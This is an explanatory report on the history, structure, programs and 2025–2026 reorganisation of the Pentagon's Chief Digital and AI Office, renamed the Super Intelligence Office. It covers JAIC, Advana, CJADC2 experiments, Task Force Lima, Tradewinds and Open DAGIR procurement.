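# The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, 2021 to 2026, and the programs its successor, the Super Intelligence Office, inherited

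## What was the CDAO, and what did it replace?

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) ran data, analytics and artificial intelligence for the US Department of Defense. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered its creation in December 2021, and it opened on 1 February 2022. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) and promised that its programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption, as Newsroom America reported in *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. The new name does not mark a technical advance, as Vincent pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Cameron Stanley leads the office, with Andy Mapes as principal deputy.

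Three of its programs matter most. GenAI.mil is a web portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial generative AI models, which write text and code on request. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence feeds on one map and lets users go from detecting a target to ordering action. The War Data Platform, called Advana until 2026, is the department-wide platform for data and analytics. Only GenAI.mil began under the office. Advana came from the Pentagon's finance staff, and the Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to apply AI to military imagery and other intelligence.

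### How the Pentagon is organized

The secretary of defense heads the department, and the deputy secretary manages it day to day. Below them are six under secretaries. Hicks outlined most of their responsibilities in a February 2022 memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The under secretary for Research and Engineering sets technology strategy and leads AI policy from basic research up to early prototypes. The under secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment deals with industry, and the comptroller builds the budget. The other three handle policy, personnel and intelligence. A chief information officer manages networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

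None of the under secretaries commands troops. The military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip the forces, and 11 combatant commands direct those forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a function, such as transport. The Pentagon calls all of these bodies "components". Most of the data that a central AI office needs, and most of the money, therefore belongs to other parts of the department.

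A program of record is a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Without that status, a promising tool can depend for years on prototype contracts and on money that its sponsors must keep finding. In 2026, for example, Pentagon leaders directed that the Maven Smart System become a program of record. Vincent linked that directive to a surge in military adoption and investment.

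Before a Pentagon office can put its data on a cloud service, which runs in remote data centers, the service must be authorized at an impact level, numbered higher for more sensitive data. Level 2 covers public material, Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers the most sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers information classified Secret. GenAI.mil is certified at IL5, according to the CDAO, so staff may enter controlled unclassified information, which law or government policy requires officials to protect.

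The Pentagon's classified information travels on separate networks. For example, the cover letter of a May 2024 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general lists one e-mail address for unclassified replies and another, on a different network, for Secret ones. Software that runs on the unclassified network must be installed and approved separately on the Secret one. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that leading AI models would soon be on every unclassified and classified network, a remark that appears alongside Lopez's *'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (2026). Fulfilling that promise would require a series of separate installations.

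### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

In October 2016, five years before the CDAO was created, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers from business, universities and nonprofits, urged the Pentagon to create a central, well-funded organization for applied AI research, as GovAI recounted in *JAIC*. By 2018 the department had about 600 AI projects under way, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication.

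On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo founding the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under the chief information officer, Dana Deasy. Services and agencies had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year but kept full authority over smaller ones, Breaking Defense reported in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). By comparison, Google's first contract for Project Maven was worth $9 million.

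Shanahan also wanted the center to supply standards, tools, shared data and a pool of experts, which every project needed and few could build alone. Data was the biggest problem. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that the military gathered a lot of surveillance and intelligence material but did not keep all of it or necessarily store it in formats that machine learning could use.

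The center's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that its projects were of two kinds (Shanahan, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). The center led "National Mission Initiatives", which addressed problems that several services shared. "Component Mission Initiatives" were run by a single service or command, with money, tools and advice from the center. One early national project was software to predict when H-60 helicopters would need maintenance, starting with the Army's. Another adapted tools from Project Maven to help with wildfires and hurricanes, and a third was meant to detect intruders on the department's networks.

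Shanahan, the new center's director, told the senators that coordinating the projects above $15 million did not mean controlling how the services carried them out or funded them. This was a narrower role than the oversight of almost all military AI that Breaking Defense had described. He could press the services to share tools and follow common testing methods, and he expected a greater role "over time, when properly resourced".

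In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, the annual bill that sets defense policy, Congress gave the center's director new authority to buy up to $75 million of AI technology, C4ISRNET (2020) reported while the bill awaited the president's approval. By then the center was shifting from building its own projects to finding and solving problems inside the military services. Congress also raised the director's place in the hierarchy, a change that bears on the later argument about the CDAO.

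### The Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer and Advana

The Defense Digital Service was older and much smaller. Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced it on 18 November 2015 as a team of engineers and data experts who would join from the technology industry for a fixed time or a single project, Nextgov reported in *Meet the New Head of the Pentagon's Digital Service Team* (2015). Brett Goldstein, its director in 2019, called his staff of about 70 a "SWAT team of nerds" in an interview with the Department of Defense's news service. Most of the civilians served two-year terms.

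The Department of Defense's *Director, Defense Digital Service (DDS)* (2017), the team's charter, gave it two unusual privileges. Its director reported directly to the offices of the secretary and deputy secretary, and he could ask for a waiver of any Pentagon rule that hindered a project. The rule's owner had four business days to answer. If the owner refused, the secretary or deputy secretary made the decision.

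It is hard to establish how well this worked because the team kept poor records. The DoD Office of Inspector General, in *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024), counted 92 projects between November 2015 and July 2021 and examined ten. Five had met their purpose, but the records were inadequate to judge the other five. The ten were not a statistical sample, so the result does not give a success rate for all 92. The auditors also confirmed a complaint about the waivers. The charter let directors request waivers, but directors had granted them to themselves, and staff then used unauthorized cloud tools to handle controlled unclassified information.

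Congress defined the chief data officer's job in section 903 of the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act. The officer has principal responsibility for making "common, usable, Defense-wide data sets" available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The section also gave the officer a right of access to all of the department's data and required the officer to report through the chief information officer, a requirement that later limited Hicks's options.

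Advana belonged to the comptroller, whose Office of Advancing Analytics ran it and gave it its name. The comptroller needed it for the audit of the Pentagon's financial statements, which depends on pulling records from many separate systems.

By the end of 2021, then, four teams with overlapping work answered to different people.

| Body | Main work | Reported to, late 2021 | What Hicks's memos did |
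|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC | AI projects with the services; coordination of those above $15 million a year | Deputy secretary | Made the new office its successor |
| Defense Digital Service | Short technical projects by staff from industry | Secretary and deputy secretary | Put the chief digital and AI officer over it |
| Chief data officer | Common data sets and access to data | Chief information officer | Moved the staff; left the officer's reporting line alone |
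| Advana team | Data and analytics platform, first for finance | Comptroller | Moved it to the new office, as far as the law allowed |

The four organizations had already worked together before the merger. According to the CDAO's own history, in 2021 the chief data officer and the JAIC started a program to bring data and AI teams to the combatant commands, and Advana's staff worked with the chief data officer on a catalog of the department's data. The Defense Digital Service reviewed both projects and recommended changes. Officials saw this overlap as evidence that the divisions between the four no longer made sense, though it could also be read as healthy cooperation. John Sherman, the chief information officer, who also ran the new office at the start, said that merging the teams would give the Pentagon "end-to-end" cohesion, from collecting and cleaning data to advanced analytics, as The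 Watch reported in *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*.

The argument is plausible, since a model is of little use to an organization that cannot feed it data, but it concerned only how the teams were organized. In the founding memo, Hicks praised the existing teams' progress and called for "stronger alignment and synchronization". She cited no failed project, duplicated system or wasted money.

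### From the first memo to full operation

Hicks signed that memo on 8 December 2021. It created the position of chief digital and AI officer, who would report directly to her from 1 February 2022. She gave an adviser, James Mitre, until 15 January to write a plan, and set 1 June 2022 as the deadline for full operation. Federal News Network (2021) reported that the Pentagon had not yet named anyone for the job or finished the detailed plans, and that the office would absorb the existing teams "in one form or another".

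The December memo named three of those teams. The new office would fully replace the JAIC. The Defense Digital Service would keep its own charter but have a supervisor between it and the secretary. The chief data officer would be "operationally aligned" with the new office but still report through the chief information officer, because section 903 required it and a deputy secretary cannot overrule a statute. The memo did not mention Advana.

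The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), the first of two memos that Hicks signed on 1 February 2022, set out the office's duties. The office would write strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, and work to remove the institutional barriers that kept other parts of the department from adopting them. It would also build infrastructure for those parts to use, spread proven tools across the department, and send in technical staff quickly in a crisis.

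Hicks also gave the office the powers of the bodies it absorbed: the chief data officer's access to all Pentagon data, the JAIC's authority to buy technology, and the Defense Digital Service's right to request waivers. She made the chief digital and AI officer a "principal staff assistant", a formal rank for senior officials who advise the secretary on a field. Sherman became acting head and kept his other job. Hicks asked for a draft law that would let the chief data officer report to the new office, and for a draft charter by 1 June.

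Her second memo of that day, on role clarity, divided responsibilities between the new office and existing ones. The chief information officer kept networks, cloud services and cybersecurity, while the new office would help set requirements for them. The under secretary for research and engineering led AI policy from basic research to developmental prototypes, and the chief digital and AI officer led adoption from operational prototypes (versions that troops try out in use) onward. The new office also took on policy for responsible AI and for how to establish that an AI system can be trusted, in collaboration with Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's operational testers. The comptroller kept the audit but now depended on the new office for Advana, so Hicks made that office responsible for ensuring that the platform itself passed audit.

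This division of responsibilities left some room for dispute. The chief digital and AI officer was to lead AI adoption and responsible AI policy and strengthen ties with industry, but had to coordinate or collaborate on each with other officials who had a stake in the same work. Hicks treated the division as provisional and told the office to "further specify its roles" by June.

The Pentagon declared the office fully operational in June 2022. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability* reported that the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the chief data officer's office no longer operated as independent entities. Hicks had wanted the new office's charter drafted by that month, but it had still not appeared when the inspector general's staff checked in January 2024, and the Defense Digital Service's 2017 charter remained in force. Hicks approved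 the new charter on 18 November 2024.

### Why the line to the deputy secretary mattered

The chief digital and AI officer needed data from the services, money that the comptroller had a say in, and networks that the chief information officer ran. The people who controlled these resources were the new officer's equals or superiors. The deputy secretary outranks every under secretary and can settle disputes between them, so an official who reports to the deputy can appeal a refusal directly and get a decision. An official who reports to an under secretary must first persuade that under secretary, who then has to win the argument with the others.

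According to the Congressional Research Service, Hicks later said that she had meant to create an "empowered" officer. The Service described the 2021 memo as moving the work from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary, but its account omits that Congress had already made this change for the JAIC's director eleven months earlier. The *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) required him to report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority" for two years. Hicks extended this direct reporting line beyond AI to data, digital services and Advana.

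The best comparison is with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military and has also moved up and down the hierarchy. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defense officials reportedly said that placing the unit under Research and Engineering had "impeded its influence". In the fiscal 2024 defense act, Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The officials had a stake in where the unit reported, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. In December 2025 the research service still listed an independent study of how reporting lines affect the Pentagon's ability to field AI as an option for Congress.

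### What rests on statute and what rests on memos

Two acts of Congress underlie the office, though neither created it. Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, which President Trump signed in August 2018, gave the secretary of defense a year to name a senior official to coordinate the development and demonstration of AI (Inside Global Tech, 2018). Patrick Shanahan had signed the memo founding the JAIC several weeks before the act became law, although accounts of the center often trace it to this section. The center's director told the Senate that his staff used the section's language to help frame its mission. Section 903 of the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act defines the chief data officer's job.

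In December 2022, Congress used the *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022) to replace the JAIC in the law with "the official designated under section 238(b)", without specifying who that was. It transferred the JAIC director's statutory powers to that official, including the authority to buy technology. Congress also removed the clause that tied the chief data officer to the chief information officer, the obstacle Hicks had run into.

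The same rewrite removed the requirement that the AI official report directly to the deputy secretary. That two-year requirement would have expired nine days later unless the deputy secretary extended it by notifying Congress. After the rewrite, the reporting line that Hicks had valued depended on her own orders.

A year later Congress named the chief digital and AI officer in law. Under the *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023), the officer may act on the secretary's behalf to "access and control" any data that a component collects or uses. The officer also chairs a council that oversees the department's use of data and AI and includes several under secretaries and the services' heads of acquisition. Congress did not specify in those provisions whom the officer reports to, which teams the office contains or how large it should be.

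With the charter of November 2024, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), Hicks canceled her three earlier memos, along with the 2018 memo that had founded the JAIC and the Defense Digital Service's charter. She placed the chief digital and AI officer directly under the secretary and made the same person chief data officer. The two posts did not stay combined. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave the data post to Gavin Kliger, a software engineer who had helped launch GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* (2026).

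A charter of this kind is firmer than a memo because it binds the whole department until someone with the authority, such as the next deputy secretary, replaces it. Nine months after Hicks signed the charter, her successor, Steve Feinberg, issued a memo moving the office under Research and Engineering.

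## What did the CDAO do from 2022 to 2024?

The office's first two permanent heads had different priorities. Craig Martell, whom the Pentagon picked in April 2022, put data first. Radha Plumb, who succeeded him in April 2024, concentrated on changing how the Pentagon bought software. Both worked toward Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which aims to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services and allies.

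### Craig Martell and Radha Plumb

Martell had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft and had earlier been a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, according to DefenseScoop's *Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first-ever Chief Digital and AI Officer, to depart*. He organized the office's work around what he called a "hierarchy of needs", with usable data at the bottom and AI at the top. He argued that delivering AI before the data, staff and rules were ready would produce "stovepipe" systems, which serve one unit and cannot exchange data with others.

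The office's main policy product under Martell was a department-wide strategy for data, analytics and AI, released in November 2023. The office also released a voluntary toolkit for responsible AI. Martell (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that most officials of his rank dealt almost exclusively with policy, while his office also had to "do and deliver". One of its products was Pulse, a set of dashboards that showed the secretary and deputy secretary the department's progress on its priorities. By the end of September 2023, 105 of the 119 measures on the main dashboard had a current value calculated from data.

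Martell's departure surprised the trade press. DefenseScoop reported in March 2024 that he would leave on 15 April, and the Pentagon gave no reason, according to C4ISRNET's *Martell, Lyft exec turned Pentagon AI boss, leaving job in April* (2024). Martell said he and Hicks had agreed early on that he would write a strategy, plan how to carry it out and give the office a structure, and that he had done all three.

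Plumb started on 8 April, MeriTalk reported. She had been deputy under secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. Her first large project was a new model for buying software. She was still in the post on 10 January 2025, ten days before the Biden administration ended. Her exact departure date and the reason she left are unconfirmed.

### CJADC2, from a detection to an order

The fullest outside account of CJADC2 is *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The services and commands buy their own systems, and CJADC2 is a concept that is supposed to make those systems work together. The Pentagon set out the goals for CJADC2 in 2019 and requested more than $1.4 billion for the work in fiscal 2025. At first, officials spoke of connecting every sensor to every "shooter", meaning any weapon that could act on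 the sensor's data. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

Suppose a US drone over the western Pacific films an unidentified warship. In most operations centers today, the video, radar reports and intercepted signals arrive on separate systems with separate screens. An analyst turns from one screen to the next, works out that all three show the same ship, and types its position into another system. GAO calls this the "swivel chair" approach. Analysts use it partly because the data have different formats or classification levels.

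The planners then take over. At Central Command, which covers the Middle East, planners used to collect information from the operations staff and the logistics staff, then combine it in documents and slides to judge whether a plan was feasible. In the Pacific example, the ship the drone filmed would have moved by the time the commander received the slides.

If CJADC2 worked as intended, software on the drone would recognize the ship and send a short report, which needs far less bandwidth than continuous video. The office tested such software, called Smart Sensor, on an MQ-9 Reaper drone during a deployment to the Indo-Pacific in fiscal 2023. The team had built Smart Sensor for use over land and had to retrain it to work at sea. Martell called the deployment extremely useful but acknowledged that some objectives needed more work.

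The drone's report would then appear with the radar and intelligence data on one map, and the software would track the ship. The staff would compare possible responses, such as shadowing the ship with a destroyer or sending an aircraft, and would see at once whether each unit had the fuel and supplies for the task. If the commander chose the destroyer, its captain would receive the order along with the rules of engagement, which set out what force the crew may use. The staff would watch on the same map as the captain carried out the order.

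Officials told GAO that even if the United States has agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, commanders cannot put the two countries on the same network unless they also have such an agreement with each other. Without one, the American staff would have to keep each country informed separately.

### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The office worked on CJADC2 mainly through a series of exercises called the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). Northern Command, which defends North America, and its US-Canadian partner command ran the first four, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Chief Digital, AI Office Launches Open DAGIR Challenge on Tradewinds*. In 2022 Hicks told the CDAO to revive the series, and the office held four events in 2023 with the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer.

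Dietlin (2023) reported that the fifth Global Information Dominance Experiment lasted four days in January 2023, with participants at the Pentagon, several combatant commands and duty stations around the world. The sixth ran from 5 June to 26 July, according to the CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance* (2023). All the services took part, as did allies.

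Each experiment focused on a particular mission or region. Engineers and military staff tested combinations of software and data on the commands' everyday networks, using live data. This exposed faults that a laboratory test might have missed. The office sorted its objectives into three groups: sharing data among the combatant commands, finding and acting on targets across the services, and sharing data with allies. Tools that worked stayed available to users, and the next experiment, about three months later, built on them.

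In the summer of 2023 Hicks gave the office until the end of the year to produce a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2. The phrase comes from the software industry's "minimum viable product", the first version good enough for real users. The Pentagon said it had met the goal during the eighth experiment, from 4 to 15 December, and Hicks announced the result on 21 February 2024. She called the capability "real and ready now" and described it as a combination of software applications, live data, working networks and new operating methods.

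Hicks said she could not reveal where the capability was or what it was for, for security reasons. DefenseScoop's *What's next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability* (2024) covered a briefing by the office's leaders that week. Martell described the capability as the first set of uses the office had tackled, and "not all of them by a longshot". Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments, said the combatant commands and the Joint Staff were already using it in real operations to see and respond to events worldwide, not just in one region. He also said the office could not deliver it on the scale it wanted because Congress had passed only stopgap funding instead of a full-year budget.

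That left outsiders with very little to check. GAO later gave two examples of what the experiments had achieved. Central Command said that, after adopting data-sharing tools from one experiment, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. That figure is the command's own, and it does not show how many of the targets were correctly identified. The second example is modest and easy to believe. The office had connected two large data systems so that planners could see a plan's logistics as they drew it up, and some of the commands GAO interviewed had adopted this.

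### Task Force Lima and the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

On 10 August 2023 the Pentagon announced Task Force Lima, which Hicks had placed inside the office to study generative AI, especially large language models, the technology behind chatbots. CDAO (2023) said Task Force Lima would develop, evaluate and recommend generative AI tools and monitor their use across the department. The task force also had to bring together the many teams already experimenting on their own.

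Task Force Lima analyzed "hundreds" of workflows and tasks that AI might improve and sorted them into 15 areas, DefenseScoop reported. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) does not give an exact count. The task force found many promising uses in operations and administration. It also found that language models invented facts, could not explain their answers and had security weaknesses, and that methods for testing them were limited. It advised leaders to use the models only for suitable tasks.

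The more practical obstacles were procedure and a shortage of computing power, which affected even the most advanced trials. The Pentagon's buying rules were designed for hardware, and its process for approving software on military networks could not keep up with the threats it was meant to address. The task force therefore recommended more trials with testers on each team, provisional approval for language models on the main cloud services, and licenses for the leading commercial models. It thought the Pentagon should pay for its own research only where commercial products fell short.

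To prevent leaks, the task force also recommended that the Pentagon expand NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two experimental chatbots on secure military systems, so that staff had a safe alternative to the public chatbots they were using. It called for research into how a model can combine many unclassified facts into an answer that ought to be classified.

Plumb closed the task force in December 2024, 16 months after it began. She said it had been due to run for 18 months but had made its recommendations within 12. Breaking Defense (2024) inferred that the task force had reported in August and that the office had spent the next four months preparing the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to succeed it. The summary described spreading the remaining work across the department but listed the CDAO as the lead for all eight next steps.

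The new cell's job was to put the recommendations into practice. According to CDAO (2025), the office and the cell were preparing in January 2025 to apply Open DAGIR, Plumb's new model for buying software, to AI infrastructure (the computing and related services that models run on). The office planned an event that spring for infrastructure companies and leading AI laboratories.

### Buying through Tradewinds

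Federal rules generally require an agency to hold a competition before it buys, and a small company may not have the time or staff to take part. Tradewinds, which the office launched in November 2022, runs an online marketplace where the competition takes place in advance. A company submits a five-minute video about its product. Each month a panel of experts from government, universities and industry scores the new videos, and those that pass become "awardable". Any government buyer can then negotiate a contract with the company without another competition.

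Tradewinds' *Year in Review* (2024) describes one sale from start to finish. Macro Solutions, a company that uses AI to modernize old code, attended a Tradewinds webinar and then submitted a video. Within five days it learned that the panel was assessing the product, and three weeks later that it had passed. A few days after that, an Air Force office got in touch, and the Air Force later bought the product.

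By September 2024 companies had made 967 submissions, of which 395 had become awardable. Tradewinds counted 32 contracts worth more than $200 million, which took an average of 51 days to reach. It said 88 percent of awards had gone to "non-traditional" vendors, a legal category for companies that have done little of the Pentagon's more heavily regulated contract work. These figures are promotional, and some are carelessly reported. The report gives 32 as the number of contracts on one page and as the number of organizations making awards on another. If there were 32 contracts, about one in twelve awardable products had won one.

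Palantir, a well-known company that already supplied the Maven Smart System, received a $33 million award through Tradewinds. If the full award is included in the $200 million total, it accounts for about a sixth of the money.

### Open DAGIR and the problem of lock-in

Palantir's award was part of Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories), a larger plan that Plumb launched in May 2024. The plan tried to avoid vendor lock-in, in which a customer cannot change suppliers without great cost or disruption. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon AI & data chief plans big initiatives for fall* (2024) explains her reasoning.

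The Pentagon can be locked in to a supplier even if it owns the raw data. In the warship example, the Pentagon owns the drone's video and the radar reports, but the supplier's software works out that they show the same ship and links that ship to a fleet, a port and a history of movements. If the supplier owns those links and the rules that produced them, a new supplier has to recreate them. Plumb therefore wanted the government to own what she called "the secret sauce that happens in the middle", as well as the data that went in and came out. She also wanted standard connections between the layers, so that the Pentagon could replace one company's application without disturbing the rest.

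Plumb wanted separate systems for headquarters staff and troops in combat, each run by the most suitable company and all able to exchange data. Headquarters staff need to search huge databases and can wait for the answer, while troops in combat need small amounts of data immediately, over radio links that an enemy may be jamming. Martell's team had begun work on a "data integration layer" in 2023. Under Plumb, officials told GAO that the layer would connect databases where they already were and that the department would have no single repository.

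The CDAO's agreement with Anduril, a defense technology company, is an example of how the office bought technology. About three years before the deal, Anduril won a competition to build a prototype of an "edge data mesh", software that lets units in the field pass data to one another without going through a central headquarters. It built the prototype under an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that is exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. The CDAO then tested the prototype in the GIDE series, where American and allied units used it to share data. On 3 December 2024, the office announced a production agreement in *DoD Chief Digital and AI Office Announces Award of Edge Data Integration* (2024). The agreement was for three years and $100 million, and any service or combatant command could use it, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril wins $100M deal from CDAO to scale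 'edge data mesh' capabilities*.

The office called the agreement a success for Open DAGIR, although the prototype work had begun well before Plumb announced the plan. The agreement's terms follow her principles because the government owns the data infrastructure and other companies can connect their applications to it. But the mesh runs on Anduril's own Lattice software, so replacing the company could still take the Pentagon a lot of work.

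The difficulty was greater with Palantir. Open DAGIR's first awards, in May 2024, were the $33 million agreement and a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System. Breaking Defense pointed out that everything in this first version depended on Palantir, which ran the data layer, the main applications and the marketplace where other companies could offer theirs. Plumb replied that the government, not Palantir, chose which companies to bring in, and that Palantir was only "one of the providers". The $33 million was to pay Palantir to connect those companies' software, which made it responsible for letting in its potential competitors.

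Officials elsewhere in the government still worried that the Pentagon could become locked in to certain vendors. Several organizations told GAO they were concerned because the office had used one contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO did not name the contractor. In January 2025 the office said it had made it easier for other companies to build applications for the Maven Smart System, and promised to have draft measures of progress on Open DAGIR's principles the following week.

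### What the auditors found

GAO published its audit of CJADC2 on 8 April 2025, after more than two years of work and interviews at all 11 combatant commands. It credited the CDAO's experiments with real progress and mainly criticized how the department as a whole was running the effort. The CDAO shared responsibility for that because it led the coordinating team jointly with the Joint Staff.

That team had written strategies, plans and technical guides since 2020, and in October 2024 it listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, from tracking targets to sharing data with allies. GAO welcomed the list but found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, was among those asking which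 projects to prioritize.

Meanwhile, the commands and services kept building their own data-sharing systems, largely in isolation. GAO warned that this could lead to duplicated work, though it did not identify specific duplicate projects or estimate their cost. Lessons from experiments also did not spread widely. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had run its own successful series of experiments, but its officers said that other units would find it hard to copy their methods without written guidelines.

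GAO also found problems that neither the office nor the coordinating team had the power to solve. One of the most serious was overclassification. Once someone marks information as closed to foreigners, the marking can be hard to remove, even when officials agree that sharing the information would serve American interests. Congress gave the chief digital and AI officer a right of access to the department's data in 2023, but that right did not determine who else could see it. Officials told GAO that they knew of nobody working on a solution.

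GAO recommended that the secretary of defense create a framework that includes a way to track progress, have units share what they learned, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the second and third recommendations and partly with the first. It replied that its existing process for managing groups of related programs would give the secretary the necessary information as the process matured. GAO agreed that this could largely address its concern, but noted that the Pentagon had not fully applied the process to CJADC2 and would still need clear guidance and accurate measures. GAO lists all three recommendations as open.

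The Pentagon's inspector general separately reviewed one part of the plan, the effort to modernize information sharing with allies, in *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (July 2025). Both reviews dealt with CJADC2 rather than the office as a whole.

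## Why was the office moved and reorganised in 2025 and 2026?

Pentagon leaders said they moved and reorganized the CDAO so that AI would reach the troops faster. Before they acted, the office had lost many of the people who ran its main projects.

### The departures of 2025

Defense One (2025) reported that on 20 February 2025 Hegseth announced plans to cut 5 to 8 percent of the department's roughly 760,000 civilian staff. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration team that looked for jobs and contracts to eliminate, was pressing for such cuts across the government. The Pentagon also offered civilians deferred resignation and approved about 22,000 people for the first round.

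Several of the office's leaders had left by May, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. They included Matthew Strohmeyer, who had led the Global Information Dominance Experiments, and the heads of analytics, acquisition and command-and-control work. Jennifer Hay, the director of the Defense Digital Service, had left with her team. Margaret Palmieri, the principal deputy, who had run the office during the change of administration, also planned to leave, DefenseScoop reported. One official said the organization was "clearly in crisis" and was losing people to both the cuts and voluntary departures.

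The office would not say how many of its staff had accepted the resignation offers, so the full loss is unknown. Defense One published the only figure, reporting that the office had lost two top architects and supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". This figure probably covers only the effort to modernize Advana, since it appears in a passage about that work.

The CDAO also closed its own chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*. An official said the closure would have little effect because every other directorate had strong technical staff, though such staff were leaving that year. The official declined to explain where the directorate's people, duties and money had gone.

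In December 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for Research and Engineering, blamed the office's own record, saying that good engineers had left because the work "wasn't moving to capability" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*, 2025). Michael had arrived only on 20 May, after many of the departures, and admitted that he knew the earlier history only from the outside. He may be partly right, since internal documents from 2023 suggested that some staff were deeply unhappy with how senior leaders ran the office. But the departures came in the same months as the administration's campaign to shrink the workforce, which his explanation leaves out.

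### The memo of 14 August 2025

Douglas Matty, who had spent 30 years as an Army officer and directed the Army's AI task force, took over the CDAO in April 2025. Four months later, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo putting the office under the "authority, direction, and control" of Research and Engineering. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* describes the memo in detail.

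Feinberg wanted to make one official, Michael, responsible for AI strategy, development and use, and to have researchers and engineers work more closely with the people who put AI into operation. He also wanted to simplify management and settle who would look after and pay for the department's large AI platforms in the long run. He presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on the Pentagon to adopt AI more widely. CDAO (2025) gave the same reason when it announced the change six days later.

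The office kept all the duties Congress had given it, including its right of access to the department's data. Feinberg did not need Congress's permission for the move because no law fixed the officer's reporting line. Advana and the Maven Smart System also stayed where they were for the time being. Feinberg gave Michael's staff 120 days to recommend who should run the two platforms, with cost estimates, and to propose changes to the office's charter.

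He also asked for a new AI strategy within 60 days, by mid-October. Hegseth signed one on 9 January 2026, almost three months after the deadline, though Michael's staff may have delivered a draft earlier. By then, Matty had left in December for Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project, and Andrew Mapes, the principal deputy, had become acting head.

### Was the move a demotion?

The move lowered the office's rank. The chief digital and AI officer had reported to the deputy secretary and now reported to an under secretary, a change the Congressional Research Service called "an effective demotion". People disagreed about how much this would matter.

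Jack Shanahan, the first director of the JAIC, argued that the move would matter a great deal because when an organization loses its direct line to the secretary or deputy secretary, the rest of the military concludes that its work "isn't a priority", whatever the leaders intended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) warned that the move could put President Trump's own plans for AI at risk. Other analysts expected new bureaucratic barriers.

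A defense official told MeriTalk that the move would create "a powerful innovation engine" without adding layers of review. But Feinberg had added one official, Michael, between himself and the office, so whether the move added review would depend on how Michael used his position.

The department could argue more convincingly that it was paying attention to AI. Michael cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six and kept AI on it. The budget request for fiscal 2026 had, for the first time, a separate line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion. But most of that money was not for the kind of work the CDAO did. The line covered drones, ground vehicles and vessels as well as software, and set aside $200 million specifically for AI and automation. Neither side's evidence rules out the possibility that AI became a higher priority for the Pentagon while the office lost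 standing.

The Congressional Research Service said Congress could consider having the CDAO report directly to the secretary. Congress had already made that change for the Defense Innovation Unit, which had also once reported to Research and Engineering.

The unit's later history shows that such a law may achieve little. In January 2026 Hegseth assigned Michael to supervise its budget, administration and strategy, but kept the director's direct reporting line to the secretary because only Congress could remove it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* noted that the director could still try to go around Michael, but Hegseth and Feinberg were unlikely to be sympathetic. The chief digital and AI officer lacked even this legal protection.

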